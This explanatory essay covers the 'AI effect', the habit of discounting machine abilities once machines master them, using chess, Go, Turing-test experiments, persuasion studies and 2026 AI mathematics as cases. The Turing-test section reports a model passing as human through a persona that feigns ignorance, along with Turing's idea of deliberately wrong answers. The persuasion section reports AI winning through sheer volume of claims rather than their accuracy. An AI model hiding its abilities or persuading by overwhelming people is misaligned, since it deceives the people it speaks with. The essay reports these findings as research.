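# The AI effect: how the list of uniquely human tasks keeps moving, and what that says about AI progress

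## What is the AI effect, and what does "exponential intelligence" mean?

The AI effect is the tendency to stop regarding an ability as intelligence, or a technique as artificial intelligence (AI), once machines have mastered it. Reading printed text is a good example. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (American Scientist, 2012) lists recognizing letters of the alphabet among early AI results, alongside playing chess and proving theorems in geometry. Today phones can read crumpled receipts, and hardly anyone considers this intelligence, though print is no easier to read than it was in 1960. Engineers call the technique optical character recognition, and American Heritage includes reading machines for the blind among the applications that people only sometimes call AI.

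Most people who bring up the AI effect are complaining that critics won't give machines credit. Some of those who think AI is improving very fast add that machine ability is growing exponentially, so anyone who dwells on what machines can't do yet will be surprised. "Exponential intelligence" is a name for that view, with no settled technical meaning.

### Where the idea came from

The founders of AI chose a goal that moves as machines improve. In their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which Dr. Dobb's' *AI* quotes, they set out to make machines "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans". Once a machine solves such a problem, that problem is no longer reserved for humans, and a field that exists to work on such problems has to find another.

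Researchers had noticed this by about 1970. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, arranged the early versions of the joke by date. In the oldest, which Donald Michie published in 1971, his colleague, the computer scientist Bertram Raphael, describes AI as "a collective name for problems" that nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer. More versions appeared in the 1980s, and they differ on what disqualifies a program as AI. In an anonymous version from May 1982, anything useful isn't AI. In another, which had appeared by September of that year, a program stops being AI once people understand how it works. By 1984 there was a version in which it stops being AI once it works at all.

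The best-known version comes from Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who later designed user interfaces at the research centre PARC. It usually goes "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", the form Douglas Hofstadter used in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book on minds and formal systems. In *CV*, an online list of his adages and coinages, Tesler calls it "Tesler's Theorem" and corrects the wording to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He dates the remark to about 1970, but both the date and the wording rest on his memory. In O'Toole's list, the theorem first appears in Hofstadter's book, and Tesler's preferred wording first appears in 2017, when the chess champion Garry Kasparov quoted it.

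The two wordings make different claims. Hofstadter's sentence is a joke about what researchers get to keep on their list of achievements, because "AI" names a research field and its techniques. Tesler's is about intelligence as an ability, and what people will accept as showing it. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its "allegedly unique intelligence", so for them whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

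Later authors often quote two descriptions of the AI effect by Pamela McCorduck, who wrote *Machines Who Think* (1979), an early history of the field. She recalled that whenever a programmer got a computer to do something new, such as play checkers well, a chorus of critics objected that this wasn't thinking. *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) starts from that passage. McCorduck also described an "odd paradox", which Wikipedia's *AI effect* quotes at length from the book's 2004 edition. Programs that achieved intelligent behaviour were soon absorbed into the fields that used them, and AI researchers were left with only the failures, "the tough nuts that couldn't yet be cracked". This second effect doesn't require critics. It could happen even if everyone admired the programs, as long as the people who used them called their work something other than AI.

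It is unclear who first called this the AI effect. Tesler says only that "others" have since given it that name. According to Wikipedia, Edward Geist credited John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", in a 2016 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. That is weak evidence, since McCarthy had died about five years earlier. Books by Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman also attribute a related saying to McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." All three cite a 2012 article by the computer scientist Moshe Vardi in *Communications of the ACM*. The earliest attribution O'Toole found was by Bertrand Meyer in October 2011, also after McCarthy's death. McCarthy may well have said it, and he may have coined the name too, but the evidence found for both dates from after he died.

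### Three claims under one name

The sayings mix three claims. In *relabelling*, a technique loses the label AI; in *discounting*, an ability stops counting as intelligence; and in *redefinition*, people change their minds about what is essential to being human. Hofstadter's wording describes relabelling and Tesler's describes discounting, so a reader who treats them as equivalent will take evidence for one as evidence for the other.

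Symbolic mathematics is a clear example of relabelling. Early AI researchers wanted programs that could factor polynomials, integrate and differentiate. They succeeded so well, O'Toole notes, that the subject left AI and became a branch of algorithm design. This happened without anyone having to decide that calculus requires no intelligence. Wikipedia quotes Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organizers, as saying that useful discoveries spun off into specialties with their own names, and outsiders then asked why the central field made so little progress. Sometimes the motive for a new label is just money. In 2006 a Pittsburgh business reporter found people who thought that even the word "robotics" hurt a company's chances of funding.

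In *Defining AI* (2016), a panel of AI researchers at Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) treated the pocket calculator as having a little intelligence but no longer as AI. The panel followed the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who defined intelligence as the quality that lets an entity "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment". It therefore placed the calculator on a spectrum of intelligence, along with animal brains and thermostats, but remarked that calculators bear little resemblance to today's AI. The panel used the name "AI effect" only for the change of label, in which people get used to a technology and stop considering it AI, and newer technology emerges.

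The reverse also happens, and may now be more common. Companies sell technologies by calling them AI. Bender (2026) objects that the label covers machine translation, automatic transcription, recommendation systems, face matching and text generators, and regards this grouping as part of a marketing pitch. Several of these technologies are decades old, and if Hofstadter's wording were a law, they should have lost the label as they came into everyday use. O'Toole himself suspects that the old attitude "may be obsolete". But people can still deny that a system is intelligent while calling it AI. Krašovec uses "AI effect" to mean denying a system's intelligence even when it behaves intelligently. This is the opposite of the ELIZA effect, in which users credit a simple program with understanding or feeling it does not have. His main case is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which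 critics still call AI even when they call it unintelligent.

Relabelling and discounting often go together, which is why people confuse them. *Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in an online notebook, describes chess playing, planning and scheduling as topics that became "just part of computing". Phones now plan complicated routes, and nobody thinks of them as minds.

Discounting is the most important of these claims, and it is harder to prove than the jokes about it suggest. A blogger made the usual case in *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do*, a 2024 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's site. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people began to say that chess was "just a game", finite and with clear rules. When IBM's Watson later won at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, they called it a parlor trick. The blogger doubts that anyone in 1974 would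 have said you could play chess without being intelligent. That is probably right, but it is a guess. To show that people changed their minds, you need to know what the same people thought before and after the machines succeeded.

When the philosopher John Searle dismissed Watson's win, he was applying a standard he had held since 1980. Vardi quotes him in Communications of the ACM as saying, "Watson doesn't know it won on 'Jeopardy!'" The remark sounds exactly like McCorduck's chorus, but Searle had long argued, in his Chinese room thought experiment, that a program could give perfect answers in Chinese and understand none of them. Krašovec's claim that denials of AI's intelligence *always* come after the machine's success is therefore wrong about Searle. McCarthy is harder to place. He supposedly complained that people stop calling things AI once they work, yet, as Wikipedia reports, he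 was disappointed in Deep Blue, which he thought was a brute-force machine with no deep understanding of chess. Either he was showing the AI effect himself, or discounting a machine's success is sometimes just good judgement about that machine.

Redefinition can also happen with animals, which Tesler mentioned. Wikipedia says, without citing a study, that when researchers find an ability such as toolmaking in another species, people decide that it mattered less than they had thought.

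Someone can also accept that machines are intelligent without changing their view of humanity. McCorduck came close to this position in a later essay for the website Edge. She thought the real issue was the social definition of "thinking" rather than any scientific one, and that resistance to the idea of machines thinking had come from a generation of Western intellectuals who based their identity mainly on their intelligence. In her view, machines were by then "thinking up a storm". They didn't think like Einstein, but most people don't either, and nobody doubts that those people are human.

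On Tesler's explanation, people can respond to a machine's achievement by discounting it or by redefining what makes humans special, and doing one leaves less need to do the other. If someone defines humans as uniquely intelligent and a machine plays superb chess, they can keep that definition by no longer counting chess as a sign of intelligence. They can also accept that the machine is intelligent and look elsewhere for what makes people special.

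### Fixed tests and doubling ponds

One way to keep the argument from shifting is to fix the test in advance. Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. If one system scores 98 out of 100 and another 99, the gap may be due to luck or a badly worded question. Researchers then write a harder benchmark. They can do this without changing their minds about what counts as intelligence, though it can look like discounting.

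A human-only task is one that people can do and that, at a stated date, no machine can do. The definition needs the date because without it a list of such tasks can never be wrong. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ and much of the disagreement about whether AGI exists comes from these differences. In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, which is at least as ambitious as AGI. Vardi cites this as an example of the early pioneers overpromising.

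Exponential growth means that a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. If it starts at size S and takes time d to double, its size after time t is S × 2^(t/d). Vardi (2023) begins the slides for *Artificial Intelligence Past and Present* with an old puzzle that asks when a lily covers half of a pond if it doubles in size every day and covers the whole pond after 30 days. The answer is day 29. The lily covers only about a tenth of one percent of the pond on day 20 and about 3% on day 25, so the pond is still about 97% clear five days before it is completely covered.

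In the exponential framing, machine ability is the lily and the tasks only humans can do are the open water. On this view, machine ability multiplies by a constant factor in each equal period, so human-only tasks disappear faster and faster, and critics miss this because they look only at what is still undone. Critics who also show the AI effect, discounting each task as soon as a machine does it, see no progress at any stage.

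The 2024 blog post includes a small test of the complaint about critics. The blogger took four things that AI could not do, according to a 2021 magazine article by Toews, and checked whether GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, could do them.

- Common sense: if a man orders a steak and leaves a big tip, what did he eat? GPT-4 got such questions mostly right.
- Continuous learning: it adapted within a conversation but kept nothing afterwards without retraining.
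- Cause and effect: the blogger thought it "pretty bad", though probably good enough to meet Toews's complaint, since people are bad at it too.
- Ethical reasoning: the verdict depended on whose ethics you asked about.

In about three years, AI had clearly done one of the four tasks and partly done another. Whether it had done the other two depended on how strictly you read the question. The blogger added that Toews probably wouldn't be convinced even by a machine that did all four, but gave no evidence for this. A single list checked once can't show whether the pace is exponential. It does show that a list of failures can go out of date quickly, and that people can disagree about whether it has.

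The framing also assumes something about how the difficulty of the remaining human-only tasks is spread out. Suppose you measure a task's difficulty by the hours it takes a skilled person, and the longest task machines can do starts at one hour and doubles every year. If there are human tasks at 1, 2, 3, 4 hours and so on, machines gain one new task in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, so the list shrinks faster and faster, as the framing predicts. But if the tasks lie at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, machines gain exactly one a year, even though the longest task they can do still doubles every year. Whether ability really grows exponentially is a separate empirical question.

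Intelligence is also harder to measure than the lilies in a pond. People disagree about which unit to use for AI, and nobody has a complete list of the things humans can do, whereas everyone agrees how to measure water lilies and can see how big the pond is. Someone who says that machines are on day 25 is therefore assuming how long the list of human abilities is.

That leaves two questions to test. When people drop an ability from their idea of intelligence, are they biased, or have they learned something from watching a machine do it? And can we use the moving boundary to predict what machines will do next, and how soon?

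## Which abilities were called uniquely human, and what was said after machines acquired them?

The best early record of what people thought machines would never do is in Turing (1950), the paper in which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for human in conversation. Turing noticed that people often objected that machines might do everything he mentioned but would never do X, and he listed sixteen examples of X. According to these objections, a machine would never be kind, resourceful, beautiful or friendly, have initiative or a sense of humour, tell right from wrong, make mistakes, fall in love, or enjoy strawberries and cream. It would also never make someone fall in love with it, learn from experience, use words properly, think about itself, behave as variously as a person, or do something really new.

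Turing wrote that people usually gave no support for these claims. He thought they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, did one job each, and were useless for even a slightly different one. He compared this to English children concluding from similarly limited evidence that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He attributed many of the machines' limits to small memories, and said that complaining about the lack of variety in their behaviour was just complaining about their storage.

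Turing also predicted the AI effect, twenty years before Tesler's theorem. He wrote that describing how a machine could do one of these things wouldn't make much of an impression, because people think that the method, being mechanical, must be "really rather base". He suspected that many of the objections were really about consciousness. His example was Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon, who had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Jefferson set this standard before any of the machines below existed, and none of them could have met it by playing or writing well, so anyone who still holds it hasn't changed their standard in response to those machines.

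Board games aren't on Turing's list. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* reprints a sample conversation from his paper in which the imaginary machine already plays chess, taking fifteen seconds to find a checkmate. The objections Turing collected were mostly about character, feeling and originality, but machines' best-known victories over people came in games.

### Checkers and chess

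Checkers is usually the first example. The best-known program of the period, Arthur Samuel's at IBM, looked ahead through possible moves and improved by playing against itself. The evidence for this case is poor. It is mainly McCorduck's recollection of a chorus of critics, which includes no names or dates. It also doesn't show that any of these critics had earlier believed good checkers required thinking, and they may never have considered the question.

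Chess is much better documented, because Douglas Hofstadter wrote down his view beforehand and then spent decades commenting on what happened. Near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he speculated that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat every human player. Programs that good, he thought, would be "programs of general intelligence".

Hofstadter based this on an argument from his friend Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion. Hearst knew of experiments in which expert players chose their moves by recognizing, almost at a glance, the kind of position and the kind of strategy it needed. The programs of the 1970s instead worked through possible continuations, and the best of them played like good amateurs. Hearst argued that programs would never reach the level of the best humans without a general ability to perceive patterns.

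Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching ahead through enormous numbers of positions, the method that Hearst thought could never be enough. It used faster computers than earlier programs had, and hardware that IBM had built for chess. Deep Blue could do nothing else, and hardly anyone believed it was generally intelligent. If it wasn't, Hofstadter had been wrong to think that playing chess that well required general intelligence.

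"Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" said Douglas Hofstadter, who made Tesler's theorem famous, in a 2013 magazine profile excerpted by Longreads. He said the program told us nothing about how people play or how Kasparov sees a chessboard. In 1979 he had thought that unbeatable chess would come only with general intelligence, but he now thought it had little to do with intelligence. His change of view is a clear example of discounting an ability after a machine acquires it.

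The example is imperfect, though, because Hofstadter also said he had felt this way since he was a beginner in AI, when he decided he didn't want to pass off a "fancy program's behavior" as intelligence. If he remembered correctly, he had always wanted AI to explain the mind, and Deep Blue failed a test he had set long before. His belief about chess did change, because he had thought tricks wouldn't be enough and they were.

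According to Melanie Mitchell's 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, Hofstadter told a room of Google engineers in 2014 that he had been "dead wrong" about chess. By then he was more frightened by EMI, a program by the composer David Cope that produced music in the style of dead composers. Hofstadter had once played an audience at the Eastman School of Music two mazurkas, one by Chopin and one by EMI, and many of the faculty mistook EMI's piece for the real Chopin. He had speculated about music in 1979, and said he would have staked his life on that speculation.

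Even so, Hofstadter doubted language models for a while. *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, a forum post, recalls an article in which he listed silly questions that the language model GPT-3 got wrong and concluded that there were "no concepts" behind its answers. In June 2023 he gave the interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*. He said that machines had started reaching goals he had thought unreachable, citing Deep Blue, the Go programs, translation, sensible answers to hard questions, and even poetry. Current systems still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, but he thought that might change very soon. He also thought less of the human mind, which seemed less mysterious to him than when he wrote his books, and he felt "diminished".

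This is the opposite of what Tesler's theorem predicts. Hofstadter still counted translation and poetry as signs of intelligence, and gave up some of his beliefs about people, rather than deciding that both tasks were mechanical after all, as he had with chess. Two years later Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, asked him whether he was still scared, and he said he was. He had once written an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether our artificial successors would count as "us". A few years later he changed the date to 2093, and now he was wondering about 2033.

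### Go

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Go has too many possible moves for a program to win by search alone. AlphaGo's neural networks, trained on human games and on millions of games against itself, suggested good moves and estimated who was winning. The program then searched ahead only along promising lines.

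According to Krašovec, people said before 2016 that Go needed something like artistic intuition and was therefore beyond machines, and after 2016 they said it was just maths. He collects four dismissals from after the match:

- Meredith Broussard wrote in 2018 that AlphaGo is not intelligent, because "it has no consciousness".
- Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri wrote in 2019 that Go has fixed rules and a closed environment, and that life is more complicated.
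- Kate Crawford wrote in 2021 that AlphaGo's surprising moves come from "statistical analysis at scale".
- James Bridle wrote in 2023 that Go, like chess, belongs to a "narrow domain of puzzles", which he contrasted with imagination and creativity.

Crawford's comment is almost exactly what Turing expected, that an achievement seems smaller once its method is described. Krašovec replies that you could equally say Lee's brain was only firing billions of neurons in complex patterns, and nobody concludes from this that Lee was playing without intelligence.

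But the first half of Krašovec's story is much weaker than the second. His evidence for what people believed before the match is a 2014 article in Wired and a 2019 book by the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy. The book came out three years after the match, so it can't show what anybody had said in advance. Krašovec cites the article for the view among computer scientists that a win was at least a decade away. Those scientists apparently expected machines to win eventually, which is very different from saying that only a human mind could play Go.

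Krašovec also doesn't show that any of his four critics ever thought otherwise. Bridle's 2023 remark would be damning if he had called Go a game of imagination in 2014, but Krašovec quotes no such statement. Broussard's objection is the one Jefferson made in 1949, and AlphaGo would have failed to meet it however well it played. Gray and Suri's point about fixed rules was as true in 2014 as in 2019. Quite possibly, the people who were unimpressed by AlphaGo had never been in awe of Go, and nobody changed their mind.

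### Conversation

Turing's test was conversation. He expected that by the end of the century educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". A 2006 essay in The New Atlantis argued that he had been wrong, since programmers "cannot pass his test" and no computer had come anywhere near real thinking.

The essay also explained in advance why passing the test wouldn't settle the matter. It said Turing had asserted, but never argued, that fooling some number of judges for some length of time shows thought. His defenders say that we judge other people by their answers too, so we should treat machines the same way. The essay denied that we do this, arguing that we accept any human as a thinking being on sight and learn from conversation only how well they think. Someone who held this view in 2006 could dismiss a successful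 machine in 2025 without changing their standard.

Machines came closer to passing the Turing test over about two years, and two cognitive scientists, Jones and Bergen, measured most of that progress. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a public online test in which OpenAI's GPT-4, with its best instructions, passed for human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for actual people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a controlled version in which GPT-4 passed 54% of the time and people 67%. Each judge in the 2024 test talked to one partner and said whether it was human. This format makes the test easier for the machine, because a judge with nobody to compare it to can give it the benefit of the doubt.

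The 2025 test removed that advantage. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for five minutes, then said which was the person. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers, who took turns as judges and as the human in the conversation, and analysed 1,023 games. A judge who guessed at random would pick the machine as the person half the time.

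When instructed to play a particular character, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games (185 out of 254), meaning that judges picked it as the human over the real person. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, playing the same character, won 56%. Without the character, GPT-4.5 won only 36% and LLaMa-3.1 only 38%. GPT-4o, also without a character, won 21%, slightly less than the 23% won by ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

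The character was an introverted nineteen-year-old who liked video games, used slang, mostly answered in under five words, and didn't know very much. Turing had also anticipated that a machine might hide its abilities. One of the claims on his list was that machines can't make mistakes, so a judge could identify one by giving it arithmetic problems. He replied that a machine built for the game would get some of them wrong on purpose. In 2025, not knowing something was one of the most reliable reasons judges gave for identifying a participant as the human.

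Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness and don't conclude from it that GPT-4.5 is intelligent. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some chose ELIZA because it was rude, and they didn't think an AI would be. In each game, though, the machine had to seem more human than an actual person, which is hard to do just by avoiding typical chatbot phrases. The experiment was also limited because the games lasted only five minutes, the judges weren't experts, and they weren't paid extra for being right.

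Deni Ellis Béchard wrote in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* that the result "barely made the news", which he sees as an example of the AI effect. A friend had told him that people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, and perhaps superhuman, and Béchard agrees with the friend that the standard for intelligence keeps changing. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* summarized the article in November 2025.

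That may be true, but silence is poor evidence of what people think. Béchard didn't count headlines, and there are more ordinary explanations. The same researchers had already announced in 2024 that people couldn't tell GPT-4 from a human. By 2025 very many people had talked to a chatbot themselves, so an experiment that confirmed their own experience was unlikely to astonish them. Some people surely did decide that the Turing test had never mattered, but others had said so all along, as in the 2006 essay.

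### Persuasion

Turing's list did not include persuasion, though it did include making someone fall in love. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 paper that found a debating system could not match professional debaters, and a 2023 review of many studies that found AI no more persuasive than people on average. These findings describe the systems of their day and do not amount to a claim that persuasion is uniquely human.

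In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, most of them at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, first reported four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 15 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or a language model. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics, so that the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened without the persuasion.

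The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), and professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinion further than every group did, by 8.2 percentage points over the ordinary workers, 5.9 over the canvassers, 5.6 over the tournament's best performers, and 4.6 over the debaters.

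To help the humans, the researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The debaters still wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied almost exactly with the coached debaters.

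The AI seems to win at persuasion through the quantity of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and about 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity that the canvassers' firm had spent years raising money for. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

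These results may not generalize far. The conversations were between strangers and in writing, and a pound isn't much money. The researchers turned off copy and paste to keep people from using AI, but this also kept the debaters from pasting in prepared arguments, which matters when speed decides the result. The effects also mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and neither side still had a detectable effect on donations.

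It is too early to say how people will respond to this, but they could already dismiss it by saying that the machine wins only because it types fast. That is roughly true, as far as the experiment shows. The dismissal would also fit the pattern Turing described, in which people lose interest in a result once they learn the method. It would help if anyone who thinks speed shouldn't count said so before the next experiment.

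### Research mathematics

The last item on Turing's 1950 list was doing something really new. He traced the objection that machines can't do this to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing replied that machines often surprised him, and asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work hadn't grown out of what their teachers taught them.

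Proving a theorem that nobody has proved before is a good test of Lovelace's claim, since you can't look the answer up. Not long ago language models were bad at much easier mathematics. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, remembers people gloating about it. Then in 2026 results arrived quickly:

- In February a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their AI models solve ten research-level problems. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model.
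- In May OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture about a question that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946: if you place n points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly distance 1 apart? The combinatorialist Noga Alon calls it one of Erdős's favourite problems.
- In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results, in fields from sphere packing to cryptography, on problems that had been open for ten years or more. According to thezvi's post, finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the price customers pay for an existing model.
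- In October OpenAI published 722 further manuscripts from an unreleased model.

Checking these results takes longer than producing them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. The August results came with 249 pages of manuscripts, which people had prepared with the model's help, and three days after the announcement Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* (2026) reported that independent review was still pending. Many of the October manuscripts come with formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Even with a formal proof, mathematicians must still confirm that the statement it proves is the one they cared about and decide whether it is interesting. The October manuscripts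 came out on the 6th, so hardly anyone outside the company had had time to read them by then.

OpenAI also chose which results to announce, and it has a product to sell. But Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have reported advances of their own.

So far mathematicians seem to discount AI's achievements less than Tesler's theorem would suggest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported in April that their shock had turned into "something more like wonder", and that some were leaving universities for AI companies. Willison (2026) quotes a June article that describes Terence Tao, one of the most admired living mathematicians, as neither dismissive nor fearful of AI, "unlike some of his peers", so some mathematicians evidently are dismissive. Both articles appeared before the August results and the October manuscripts, so they don't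 show how mathematicians reacted to either.

According to the article, Tao expects large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical grunt work. This draws a new boundary, with creativity on the human side. Since it dates from June 2026, readers can later check whether people still call the same parts of the job "creative".

### Which cases fit the AI effect?

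| Ability | Claim beforehand | What the machine did, and how | Reaction afterwards | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | No dated claim known | Samuel's program searched ahead and learned by playing itself | Unnamed critics: "that's not thinking" | Can't tell |
| Chess | Hofstadter, 1979: unbeatable programs would need general intelligence | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by very fast search | Hofstadter, 2013: "so what?"; 2014: he had been "dead wrong" | Largely, and the critic later conceded |
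| Go | Computer scientists, 2014: at least ten years away | AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 with neural networks, self-play and search | Broussard, 2018: no consciousness; Bridle, 2023: a narrow puzzle | Looks like it, but no critic is on record both before and after |
| Conversation | A 2006 essay: computers can't pass Turing's test, and passing wouldn't prove thought | GPT-4.5, playing a character, won 73% of its games in 2025 | Little news coverage | Not for the essay, which stated its objection beforehand |
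| Persuasion | Studies from 2021 and 2023: no better than people | Language models beat debaters and canvassers in text, by giving more information faster | Too early | Too early |
| Research mathematics | Lovelace, 1842: the machine originates nothing | OpenAI's models produced new proofs in 2026, many still unreviewed | Wonder from some mathematicians, dismissal from others | Too early, though wonder points the other way |

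Chess is the only case in which the same person is on record before and after a machine acquired the ability, and even that person had a second, older standard that Deep Blue never met. Most people who complain about moving goalposts have in mind the dismissals of machines' success at Go, but those dismissals don't show that anyone changed their standards. Broussard's objections to AlphaGo and Searle's to Watson were far older than the machines. Whether it is reasonable to ask more of a machine once it has passed a test is a separate question.

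These six abilities are also not a representative sample, because they are famous for having been acquired by machines. Choosing examples only from tasks that machines have learned to do makes it look as if they will learn to do every task. Games are overrepresented too, because a match with a winner and a date makes a good story.

Turing's list of things people said a machine could never do is a fairer sample, because he wrote it before anyone knew which of them machines would manage. Seventy-six years later, the results are mixed. Machines certainly make mistakes, and language models use words properly. If the new proofs hold up, it will be hard to insist that machines never do anything really new. Whether a chatbot is kind or can tell right from wrong is still debatable, and nobody has shown that a machine enjoys strawberries and cream, which was also on the list.

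The reactions are also a selected sample. Krašovec looked for dismissals of AlphaGo in books and articles by critics of AI. He might have found different reactions if he had asked professional Go players. Hofstadter's change of mind was widely reported because he was a famous sceptic, and sceptics who don't change their minds get less coverage.

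## Why does a solved problem stop counting as intelligence?

The name "AI effect" was in print by May 2002, when Prospect published *There's more to AI than meets the eye*. The article's example was software that reads handwriting. Once it became a useful product, people decided it had never been AI.

Prospect gave two reasons. Rodney Brooks, an AI researcher at MIT, thought that each time researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, "it stops being magical", which is discounting. Researchers had also gradually dropped the term AI since the late 1980s, calling their work neural networks, agent technology or case-based reasoning instead, which is relabelling. Others have suggested that people can't imagine intelligence without self-awareness, or that professions protect their territory. All four explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

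### Explaining the trick

According to Brooks, once people understand how a program does something, they call it "just a computation". *Why People Think Computers Can't* (Minsky, 1982) has an example you can try on yourself. Bill's father's uncle is twice as old as Bill's father. In two years, Bill's father will be three times as old as Bill. Their three ages now add up to 92. How old is Bill?

STUDENT, a program that Daniel Bobrow wrote in 1965, could solve algebra word problems from the English text. Most students find turning the text into equations much harder than solving them. STUDENT relied on rules of thumb, such as that "is" usually means "equals". In a problem about the ages of Bill and his relatives, it had no information about what an uncle is and used only the resemblance between the phrases "Bill's father's uncle" and "Bill's father". It treated "age" and "old" as signs of a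 number to put into an equation, without connecting either word to time. With a couple of hundred tricks like these, it sometimes got the right answer.

Most readers will now think less of STUDENT than they did a paragraph ago, although it solves exactly the same problems.

Minsky thought a bad argument lay behind this reaction, at least where creativity is concerned. Most people, he wrote, believe that creativity needs a magical gift nobody can explain, and that anything a machine does can be explained. Together, these beliefs imply that no machine can be creative, and no achievement could refute this, because someone could always explain how the program worked. Minsky rejected the first belief. He saw no reason to think creativity would stay unexplained just because nobody could explain it yet.

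Minsky also thought the comparison with people was unfair, because we see a program's steps but hardly any of our own. When you listen to someone, your ears turn vibrations into signals and your brain somehow turns those into words, without your noticing. He thought most of what people believe about their own minds is guesswork. For all we know, people understand the word "uncle" through a much larger collection of tricks. He asked whether STUDENT was avoiding real meanings or whether meanings just are "clever bags of tricks".

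This explanation predicts that people who know a program's method will rate it lower than people who have seen only its answers, and that programs nobody can explain will keep their reputation for intelligence longer. Modern neural networks should therefore keep theirs for a long time, since even their developers can't say in detail how they reach an answer. But Kate Crawford could still dismiss AlphaGo's moves as statistical analysis, a term too general to explain how the program chose them. If such a vague description is enough, people can stop being impressed by a program without understanding it, as long as they believe that somebody does.

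### ELIZA and its users

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, had the same idea as Brooks much earlier. In his 1966 paper on the program, he wrote that a program's magic crumbles once its workings are explained plainly. ELIZA used very simple rules, such as swapping "I" and "you" and turning statements into questions. If you typed that it hated you, it asked what made you think so. If you used the word "everybody", it asked whom in particular you meant. Its best-known version needed almost no knowledge of the world because it imitated a psychotherapist who mostly repeats patients' statements back to them.

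According to the linguist Emily Bender, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realize that ELIZA understood nothing, and he was shocked when people didn't. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private, and psychologists were excited about using it to make therapy more widely available. He concluded that even a short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

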